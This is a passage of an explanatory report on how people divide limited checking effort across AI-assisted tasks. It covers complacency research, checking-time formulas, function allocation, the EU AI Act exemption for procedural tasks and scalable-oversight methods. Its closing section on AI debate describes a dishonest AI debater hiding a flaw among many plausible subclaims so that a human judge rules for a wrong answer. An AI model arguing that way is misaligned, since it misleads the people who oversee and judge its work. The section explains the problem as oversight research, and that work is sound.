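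This is a serious objection to some of the experiments described earlier. In the flight simulation where people caught only 33% of a reliable routine's failures, checking the gauges more often would have left less time for the manual tasks. Bahner and colleagues had a better benchmark, since they knew which readings the students needed to confirm each diagnosis. But confirming every diagnosis completely may not have been the best use of the students' time either.

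*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the criticism. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation, and the way with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had grown complacent. The result depends on the penalties in one simulation, and reliability can matter a great deal in other settings.

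The Aerossurance article also describes Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal to stop using the word "complacency" and say instead whether the person did not perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. Only the first is a lapse as this report uses the word.

### Where people look

Wickens's model of attention describes where people actually look, using four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens and Sebok report that it predicted how pilots spread their attention around a 747 cockpit with a correlation of 0.85. *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) describes how the model was built into software that simulates pilots. This version gives each factor a weight for how strongly it influences the person. It calculates the value of looking somewhere by multiplying each task's importance by the relevance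 of that place to the task, then adding up the results. In the paper's example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and keeping to speed and heading has 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display, which helps only with the second task, has a value of 0.08.

Expectancy and value are good reasons to look at something, and effort is a fair reason to look at it less. Salience is a good reason only if the designer has made important things stand out.

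But a model that predicts attention well can still be a poor guide to checking. Expectancy means how often a display changes, not how often it is wrong. Gore and colleagues give the example of an altimeter during a controlled descent. The pilot expects it to fall at a constant rate, so has little reason to watch it. A column of converted vitamin D levels is just as uneventful, even when the figures are wrong. The model also adds expectancy to value, whereas the expected harm from an error is its probability times the damage it would do.

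### Dividing a fixed number of minutes

An overseer who knew the risks could use a simple formula to divide her time. For each subtask, let p be the probability that it contains an error, c the harm the error would do, and k how easy the error is to find. After t minutes of checking, an error remains undetected with probability exp(−kt). After ten minutes, about 37% of errors remain undetected if k = 0.1, but fewer than 1% if k = 0.5.

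The overseer wants to minimise her total expected loss, which is the sum over all subtasks of

p·c·exp(−kt),

while the minutes add up to a fixed total. Extra time on a subtask reduces this loss at a rate of

p·c·k·exp(−kt) per minute.

If this rate is higher for the conversions than for the argument, she can do better by moving time from the argument to the conversions until the rates are equal. At the optimum, then, p·c·k·exp(−kt) is the same for every subtask that gets any time. A subtask should get no time only if its initial rate, p·c·k, is no higher than the rate for the subtasks that do.

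Suppose the officer has 30 minutes for two parts of a report, and an error in either would do 100 units of harm. The judgement part has a 10% chance of an error that is hard to find (p = 0.10, k = 0.1). The routine part has a 2% chance of an error that is easy to find (p = 0.02, k = 0.5). For both parts, p·c·k equals 1, so the rates are equal when

exp(−0.1 × judgement minutes) = exp(−0.5 × routine minutes).

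The judgement part should therefore get five times as long as the routine part, or 25 minutes against 5.

| Minutes on judgement part | Minutes on routine part | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 29 | 1 | 1.76 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.37 |
| 15 | 15 | 2.23 |

The case for uneven checking is strong here, because splitting the time evenly more than doubles the expected loss and is nearly as bad as ignoring the routine part. But a single minute on the routine part removes almost a third of the loss from ignoring it. When a part is easy to check, the first minutes of checking are more valuable and the later ones less so, which favors a short check over none.

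Even with the best division, about 8% of the errors in each part get through. An officer who missed one of those errors would have done nothing wrong, which illustrates Moray and Inagaki's point.

The officer should skip the routine part only if its error rate, p, is below about 0.1%. After 30 minutes on the judgement part, further time there reduces the loss by exp(−3), or about 0.05, per minute. Time on the routine part initially reduces the loss by p × 100 × 0.5, or 50p, per minute, so skipping it is optimal only if 50p is below 0.05.

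She doesn't need to know the error rate exactly. If she thinks it is 0.5% when it is really 2%, the formula still gives the routine part 2.7 minutes, and her expected loss rises only from 0.99 to 1.17. But if she thinks it is 0.05%, she skips the part and believes her expected loss is about 0.55, when it is really 2.50.

### What the formula leaves out

The most obviously unrealistic assumption is that every minute of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Some checks, such as reading down the column of converted figures, can never reveal the error, so for them k is zero. Others find nothing until she has opened the original surveys, and then find errors quickly. Stopping such a check after two minutes may make it worthless, so she should either finish it or skip it.

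Ease of checking also depends on the person. Because of the prevalence effect, an overseer who rarely sees a wrong unit is likely to be worse at spotting one. If this lowers k for the routine part from 0.5 to 0.25, the best time to spend checking it rises from 5 minutes to about 6.6. Rare errors are a reason to check less, but the overseer's reduced ability to notice them can be a reason to check for longer.

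A routine error may also cause harm later in the work. The harm of a wrong unit is the wrong decision about supplements, not the few seconds needed to correct the unit. An officer who counted only those seconds might set c at 1 instead of 100, and under the formula she would then skip checking that part. Adding up the losses for each part also leaves out how one part depends on another, as the argument depends on the conversions.

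Reports may also share errors. Suppose 50 reports each have a 2% chance of a conversion error. On average one report will be wrong, whether the errors are independent or all come from the same program. If the errors are independent, one or two reports are likely to be wrong, and it is almost impossible that most of them are. If they come from a shared fault, there is a 98% chance that every report is right and a 2% chance that all 50 are wrong.

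A check of the shared program protects all 50 reports, so it could prevent 5,000 units of harm instead of 100. Putting 5,000 into the formula raises the routine part's share from 5 minutes to about 11.5 and lowers the error rate below which skipping is justified to about 0.002%. But if each of the 50 officers thinks only about her own report, none of them has a reason to use the larger number.

The formula also doesn't allow for delay. It assumes the officer's total time is fixed, but she might get another half-hour by asking for it. Its most serious flaw is that it assumes she knows p.

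### When nobody hears about the errors

An overseer learns the error rate of a part of a task by checking it. If she overestimates the rate, she will keep checking, find few errors and lower her estimate, but if she underestimates it enough to stop checking, she won't see the errors that would correct her.

It also takes many checks to justify skipping a part. If the error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors in 50 checked reports would still be about 36%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the officer would need about 3,000 independent checks without an error. A hundred correct conversions would rule out only rates above about 3%. So it matters how a conversion program works. If it rejects every figure without a unit label, the officer has a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on a long record.

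People may also treat a lack of trouble as stronger evidence than it is. The Aerossurance article describes a 2015 railway near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster. The track workers had walked back from their site once that day without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could do the same after lunch.

Targeted checking can do a lot of good despite this problem. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) mention New York City's inspections for illegally subdivided homes, which can be serious fire hazards. When inspectors followed up the most alarming complaints, 13% of their visits led to an order to vacate. After analysts combined the city's records to predict where the worst cases were, the share rose to more than 70%. But we can learn little from these percentages about the buildings that nobody visited.

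Che and colleagues model a world that switches at random between a safe state and a risky one. The overseer cannot see which state it is in. For an AI system, the switch might be a new version of the model or a laboratory that starts reporting in a different unit. Finding a violation proves that the state is risky, while a check that finds nothing makes the overseer more confident that it is safe. If she stops checking, her estimate of the risk drifts back to the long-run average.

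The paper compares three policies. In the first, an overseer ignores past findings and acts on the average risk. In the second, she uses past findings but checks only when the expected harm at that moment outweighs the burden of checking. In the third, she also considers what she would learn from a check. In the long run, the second policy does no better than the first, because the overseer stops checking just when she would learn something useful, so her data never improve her decisions enough to matter.

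In an invented example, a conversion tool works perfectly for an average of nine months, then breaks for an average of one month, making errors at a rate of ten a month while broken. Over the long run, it averages one error a month. Checking every conversion would catch all the errors, but the work would be as much of a burden as 1.2 errors a month.

A short-sighted overseer who has just found an error checks everything until the chance that the tool is still broken falls below 12%, when checking is no longer worth the effort. She then stops for good, because without new evidence her estimate settles at 10%. She misses one error a month, the same as if she had never kept records.

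Suppose she instead keeps checking one conversion in eight, chosen at random. Whenever she finds an error, she checks everything until half a month has passed without another. Her average loss, counting the checking itself, falls to about 0.62 a month. Most of the random checks wouldn't be worth doing just for the errors they catch, but they are worthwhile because she learns from them when to check more.

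Similarly, under the best policy in the model, the overseer reduces her checking to a steady minimum instead of stopping when her estimate of the risk falls to a certain level. This applies only when the frequency of violations is in a middle range. If violations are common enough, she should always check everything, and if they are rare enough, she should eventually stop. In both cases, all three policies end up the same.

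Short-sighted checking does better if errors sometimes come to light without any checking, for example because a victim complains, since the overseer can then stop checking and still learn that something has gone wrong. Che and colleagues find that this advantage vanishes as such reports become rarer. If a program crashes on a missing unit, the overseer learns of the problem without checking, but a program can also misread the unit without any visible sign.

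## How does a part of a task come to be judged mechanical?

The public health officer spends no time on the unit conversions because she thinks of them as work for a machine, though she has never seen an error rate for them. Researchers have argued since 1951 about the belief that a task divides neatly into machine parts and human parts.

### Dividing work between people and machines

In 1951, ten researchers produced a report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It included eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, now known as the Fitts list. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from examples and exercising judgement. Machines are better at reacting quickly and with great force, repeating routine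 operations, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers call dividing jobs in this way function allocation.

By these standards, the AI system should convert the units and the officer should judge the recommendation. But the list compares how well people and machines do a job. A machine can be better than a person at converting units and still make errors that somebody should check for. Fitts and his colleagues also gave a much less famous warning, urging caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over if they broke down.

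In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what automation leaves for people to do. Designers who see the operator as unreliable try to remove the operator from the system, but designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. The operator also keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge calls this "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and adds that designers may give little thought to supporting it (quoted in Inner Airmanship, 2018). Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) notes that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

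Bainbridge also saw a problem with checking. If a computer has taken over a decision because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person can, the operator cannot follow the decision step by step and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. An average vitamin D level of 30.8 ng/mL, for example, seems acceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's conclusion that supervisors of automation need to be skilled to know what to look for.

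Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject altogether lists like Fitts's, which divide work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). Such lists rest on the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the rest. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how people and machines can get along together.

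Suppose an assistant in the health office used to copy the figures into a table by hand. To do this, the assistant had to open every survey, and so would see the unit, the number of residents tested, and perhaps a note that one care home already gave out supplements. When the AI system takes over the copying, nobody does that reading any more, because nobody had listed it as a subtask to reassign.

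Designers still have to decide who does what, and "make them get along" doesn't tell them. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a general theory. They argue that it does well on six criteria for judging theories: it is plausible, simple and easy to interpret, explains and describes what happens, and applies widely. Roth and colleagues, who reviewed methods of function allocation in 2019, offer a more modest defence. According to *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), they concluded that such methods are for exploring the trade-offs between different ways of dividing the work.

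Critics of the list could accept this second defence if the designer considers how each option affects the person's remaining job. For example, a designer could compare letting the AI system convert everything with having it show each original figure and unit, so that a person confirms the unit before the conversion. The second option is slower, but it keeps some of the reading the assistant used to do.

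### Four meanings of "mechanical"

People who call part of a task mechanical may mean that it is easy for a person, that it has low status, that it follows explicit rules, or that little depends on it. Many subtasks have only some of these properties, but people may infer one from another because the properties often occur together.

| Subtask | Easy for a person | Low in status | Explicit rules | Low in consequence |
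|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting holiday photos in date order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Converting vitamin D levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counting people in a photograph | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the use |
| Labelling eye scans to train an AI system | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Calculating a spacecraft's course | No | No | Yes | No |

In the formula for dividing the officer's minutes, consequence corresponds to the harm, c. Ease, status and rules are at best clues to the probability of an error, p.

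Rules are a limited clue to whether part of a task is mechanical, even if they seem the best one, as geneticists have found over many years. The human gene Septin 2 used to have the symbol SEPT2, which Microsoft Excel's default settings convert to the date 2 September. MARCH1, another gene, becomes 1 March. Researchers had described the problem in print by 2004.

*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) used a program to scan spreadsheets published with papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. About a fifth of the papers with gene lists in Excel contained gene name errors. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya and colleagues, 2021) scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 out of 11,117, or 31%. The later scan also caught dates that had turned into the five-digit numbers Excel uses to store them, so the problem had not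 necessarily become more common.

Copying a gene symbol is easy, dull and governed by rules. Excel followed its rule every time, but the rule was wrong for genes. The extent of the damage is less clear, because the surveys counted affected papers but did not establish how many conclusions changed. Perhaps few did, since other researchers are the main users of these lists. But anyone who searches an affected list for SEPT2 will wrongly conclude that the gene is not there. In 2020 the committee that names human genes changed SEPT2 to SEPTIN2, and in 2023 Microsoft gave users a way to turn off the date conversion.

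Another reason for caution about rules is that an AI system may not do a task by following the rules that describe it. An ordinary conversion program multiplies every figure in the same way, so a hundred correct results are good evidence about the next one. A language model that writes out the converted figures directly might convert nine correctly and get the tenth wrong. If it writes a short program to do the conversions, the officer can check that program once. She can't tell from the finished table which method the model used.

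Low status is a worse clue, because it can make errors more likely. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan and colleagues at Google, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who built AI systems for high-stakes uses in India, East and West Africa and the United States about how they collected, labelled and cleaned data. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a chain of problems that begins with a problem in the data, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one case, a model for detecting eye disease had been trained on clean images and failed on images with specks of dust.

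The interviewees got credit for building models and much less for looking after data. Damage from neglected data tended to show up late, when it was hard to trace. Interviews like these can't give a failure rate, since people remember the projects that went wrong. Data work is also difficult, which may explain some of the failures. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat low prestige as a sign of low risk. The officer could make the same mistake, because nobody has ever praised her for checking a unit.

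### Ease for people and reliability in AI

Human assistants are usually more reliable at jobs that people find easy. Someone who can choose between three statistical models can almost certainly count the rows in a table, because people learn to count long before they learn statistics. The officer may reason the same way about her AI system, and assume that if it can produce such an expert analysis, it must have got the units right.

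AI systems don't acquire abilities in order of how easy people find them. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People find seeing easy because evolution has equipped them for it, and they are unaware of most of the work involved.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how reliably 18 AI models answer questions that most people find easy. They started with elementary AI errors that people had shared on social media, sorted them into narrow abilities, and wrote new questions for each ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that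 a leading model's failure would seem absurd.

The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has one starting question and three variations on it (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

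The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given several tries they succeeded at least once on every family. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and all four versions, the average fell to 85.8%. The best model, which Faisal identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

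Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) breaks this down further, with 31% involving a misjudged position, direction or path and 23% involving miscounted objects. Images caused a disproportionate share of the errors, since 58% of the questions included one. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

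If the officer tries her AI system on one survey and it reads the unit correctly, she learns that it can read units, but much less about whether it will do so every time. Small failure rates add up over a long job. If each step has a 97% chance of being right and the steps are independent, a job of 23 steps has only an even chance of being right throughout. These odds are probably too pessimistic for ordinary office work, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that models had failed. Their test shows that models can fail at easy things, but it doesn't provide an estimate of p for the officer's task.

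Other tests suggest that models struggle mainly with seeing. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests visual perception, models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and 62% of the counting questions were not answered correctly by any model. The best score for reading text in images was 45.3%. A stronger model could still do worse at a particular task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, did worse than Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours. An office that switches to a stronger model may therefore find that some easy step has become less reliable.

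On written questions, the gap between people and AI has narrowed or closed. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about everyday reasoning, including trick questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on it. Its makers once wrote on its website that people outperformed every model tested, but they have since crossed that sentence out. The officer should probably worry more about vitamin D levels that her AI system read from a chart or a scanned page than about levels it copied from text.

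Errors in the tests can hide a model's remaining failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that wrong answers were pervasive in benchmark answer keys. When a model scores 95% on such a test, people can easily blame the other 5% on bad questions. Writing answer keys is the kind of data work that Sambasivan's interviewees said nobody wanted to do.

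### What office workers report

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers how they used AI at work. The participants described 936 real examples and reported thinking critically in about 60% of them. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people more confident in their own abilities reported more.

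Some participants said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial or they trusted the AI with it. Others checked carefully because a mistake could have harmed them or their work. The researchers worry about people simply relying on AI for routine, low-stakes tasks, and they cite Bainbridge's argument that someone who hands over the routine cases loses the practice needed to judge the exceptions.

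Participants decided for themselves which tasks were low-stakes, and the survey could not show whether they were right. Some confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically. Because the survey relied on self-reports, it is better evidence of how people justify light checking than of how much they check.

### "Narrow procedural tasks" in European law

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar judgement about which tasks matter. An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, which carry extra duties, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and asylum. Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. As the law firms Freshfields and Cuatrecasas explain, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

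- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data or sorting documents into categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, for example by polishing the language of a finished document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

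The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances, behaviour or performance at work.

According to the Act's preamble, narrow procedural tasks pose only limited risks, even in a sensitive area, and preparatory work should have very little effect on the assessment that follows. The Commission also has a practical aim, quoted by the compliance company Modulos, of avoiding "unnecessary regulatory burdens" for most AI systems in the listed areas. This is the officer's problem on a larger scale, since attention spent on harmless filing tools is taken from systems that rank job applicants.

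But a procedural task can decide an outcome. Suppose an AI system turns job applications into a table for a recruiter. If it records ten years of experience as one year, and the recruiter sorts the table by experience, nobody may open that application. The system would then have materially influenced the decision, so it should not qualify for the exemption. However, the provider must assess this before the system goes on the market, when it may not know how recruiters will use the table.

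The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit the exemption. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly and would deny the exemption to any part of a larger system, including a system of AI agents, whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Freshfields describes a small exception for separable components that do purely procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A company therefore could not split a hiring agent into twenty clerical steps and exempt them one by one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that human intervention does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

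The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft in May 2026, and according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, it plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission can also add to or modify the four conditions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, clarifies when AI in a product counts as a safety component, which can make it high-risk. According to its preamble, a system does not perform a safety function if its only purpose is something like convenience, efficiency or automation. A system's purpose is an uncertain guide to what happens when it fails, though the preamble also says that the definition should cover systems that could harm people or property. The amendments also postponed the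 duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Court of Justice took a different approach to preparatory work in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency for the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

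EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If the score were mere preparation, those restrictions would not apply to SCHUFA. The lender would be responsible for the decision but could not explain a calculation it had never seen. To avoid this gap in protection, the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

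SCHUFA's scores would also be high-risk under the AI Act, because credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list and involves profiling. But the Court looked at how much lenders relied on the score in practice, whereas Article 6(3) starts from what the provider intends the system to do. The Court's approach is more useful for the officer, because converting units would ordinarily be called preparatory work, yet her recommendation depends entirely on whether the converted average falls below 20 ng/mL.

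## What happens to human checking when a task is split into pieces?

The public health officer's report already had six obvious parts, and she only had to decide how long to spend on each. Researchers in scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided, split tasks up deliberately. They hope that this method, called task decomposition, will let someone who cannot judge the whole judge it a piece at a time, while AI systems handle most of the pieces.

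*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. People may judge the designs poorly on their own, and data on how the designs turn out would take ten years to arrive. The comparison is easier if someone asks separately about usefulness, cost and risk, then keeps splitting those questions into smaller ones, such as how much similar projects cost.

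When a task is split so that a person sees only some of the pieces, nobody looks at all of the work. Whether that is safe depends on which pieces the person sees and what has to be true of the rest.

### Four ways to divide the work

Christiano and colleagues call their method iterated amplification. It works like this:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and breaks it into subquestions.
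2. Copies of an AI model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification as a person answering a question with access to a model, but notes that in practice a human isn't always needed. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so most of the training runs without the person.

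The researchers tried the method on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. However, a fixed program split up the puzzles, and the researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

Factored cognition is the broader idea of dividing reasoning into separate workspaces. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an approach in which people do the subtasks and AI learns to replicate and extend their reasoning.

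Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, splits up the work of judging an answer rather than the work of producing it. In ordinary reward modelling, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. In the recursive version, when outputs are too complicated for people to compare unaided, models already trained on easier tasks help them. For the vitamin D report, one model might check the references and another the arithmetic.

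In process supervision, a person rates each step of a worked solution instead of only its final answer. Developers can train a reward model on these ratings and then use the model to rate steps that nobody has read.

| Method | What a person sees | What a model does | What must be true of the unseen part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The question, the subquestions and the model's answers to them | Works out those answers | The answers help enough that combining them beats asking the model once |
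| Factored cognition | One subtask at a time | Other subtasks, after learning from people's work | Each subtask makes sense without the others |
| Recursive reward modelling | The output and the helpers' findings | The detailed checks | The helpers' findings are accurate |
| Process supervision | Every step of some solutions | Rates the steps of the others | The model rates steps as a careful person would |

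Some evidence suggests that the quality of individual steps matters. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) tested this by training a small language model on worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. Two "teacher" models wrote the solutions. Both got the final answer wrong about 90% of the time, but one made fewer wrong steps. The small model scored 12 points higher on a standard test when trained on that teacher's solutions.

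The same study also found that training on full solutions, 90% of which had wrong answers, worked better on several hard tests than training on perfectly correct solutions to the subtasks. The experiment tested how models learn, not how people check, but it suggests that correct pieces can lack something the whole contains, perhaps how to fit them together.

He and colleagues count a step as correct if its logic is sound, even if it uses a wrong number from an earlier step. By that standard, the averaging step in the officer's report is correct, and only the conversion step is wrong.

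### Summarising books from 200 passages

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied decomposition to a realistic task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A person needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so judging thousands of summaries against the books themselves was impractical.

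A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. This produced a tree of summaries, usually with four levels, and only the bottom level, the "leaves", summarised the original text directly. At any level, a person could write a summary for the model to imitate or choose the better of two that the model had written. Either job took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

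The researchers spread this human feedback over the tree in three phases. At first, people worked only on the opening passages of each book, because the higher levels would be useless until the lower summaries were passable. Next, they added the summary that combined those opening passages. Finally, they worked on the whole tree, with a program picking a level at random and then a task at that level.

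This rule divides attention equally among levels but not among pieces. In a tree with four levels and 200 leaves, it picks the final summary a quarter of the time and any particular leaf once in 800 times. That may be sensible, since readers see only the final summary and the leaves are similar. But it works only if people's feedback on some passages makes the model reliable on the others.

Above the bottom level, people judged each summary only against the model-written summaries directly beneath it. If one of those was wrong, a faithful summary of it would repeat the error and still deserve a good rating. Wu and colleagues would have liked people to consult the original text when something looked confusing. They decided against it because their models could not take in enough text at once and it would have made the work harder to organise.

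Someone who checks a summary against the right passage can still miss an error if the passage is too short. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A person comparing the summary with the same passage might well have approved it.

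To test the finished system, pairs of people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, as did some written by people. But on average the model's summaries scored significantly lower than people's, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. The model's summaries of whole books also scored well below its work on any of the individual tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from level to level.

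People also agreed less about which summary was better when the lower-level summaries were incoherent, so errors at lower levels harmed both the work and the checking. But the tree made errors easier to trace, because someone who doubted a fact in the final summary could follow it down through the levels to the original passage without reading the whole book.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 50 pieces and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that nobody detects. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

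1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%. With 200 pieces, the number of leaves in a typical book, it is about 87%. To keep the chance below 5% with 50 pieces, the undetected error rate in each would have to be about 0.1%.

Some of these errors will be harmless. A wrong detail about a minor character may disappear when the model condenses ten summaries into one. If only one error in ten affects the final result, the chance of a damaging error in 50 pieces falls from 39% to about 5%. The officer's recommendation also held up with one wrong unit, but not with two.

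If the errors share a cause, as with the faulty conversion program behind 50 reports, an error somewhere is less likely than if the errors were independent, but one fault can spoil all 50.

Splitting a task can also create errors that don't belong to any one piece. Suppose the officer asks one colleague to check the extracted figures and another to check the conversions. A survey gives an average of 40 nmol/L, and the AI system copies "40" into a column headed ng/mL. The first colleague compares the numbers and sees 40 in both places. The second sees a column already labelled ng/mL and agrees that it needs no conversion. The wrong unit gets through even though each colleague correctly checked their piece as they understood it.

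### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Developers could have an AI system point out the piece most likely to be wrong, instead of having people check a sample of the pieces. This is the idea behind AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a person judges. One debater splits its argument into smaller claims, the other challenges one of them, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for the person to judge.

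*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large pull request. A second AI system says that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing its calculation. The second says that a library, existing code that the function uses, doesn't behave as claimed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the office runs a different version, so the human reviewer now has to check only a version number.

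Few reviewers would have started with the version number, which looks routine. Debate can therefore draw attention to a mechanical piece that a person would have skipped, but only if the opposing debater can find the flaw.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims that are very hard to settle. Each claim looks acceptable. Both debaters may know that there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can say where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments.

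For example, suppose a wrong answer rests on 50 steps, only one of them is false, and nothing makes it stand out. An honest opponent has to name one step for the judge to examine. If it chooses at random, it names the false one 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, even a careful judge examines a sound step, finds nothing wrong, and rules in favour of the wrong answer.

One way to avoid this is to stop splitting the task. In 2024 Brown-Cohen and others proposed a version of debate in which the debater must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the pull request, the debater would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, which loses much of the benefit of debating only one small part.

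Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but changes who has to find the flaw:

1. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

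In the older form of debate, the honest opponent loses if it cannot find the flaw in the argument. Here, the estimator can give low probabilities to claims it has reason to doubt, and it wins if the prover cannot show that any of those probabilities is wrong. If the prover's code fails for a reason neither system can identify, the prover has no reliable way to win.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover and needs only about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can win only if it can split its argument into solvable subclaims in a stable way, which roughly means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion.

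Long chains of necessary steps tend to fail this condition. Suppose that a conclusion needs all of 50 independent claims to be true. If the estimator gives each claim a 99% probability, the conclusion has a 61% probability. At 97% each, the conclusion's probability is only 22%. A program with many overlapping tests is more likely to meet the condition, because doubts about any one test barely matter.

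A correct argument that has no stable version will lose. The researchers accept this because the method can't tell true arguments from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Lack of stability makes the method less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version has the new definition.

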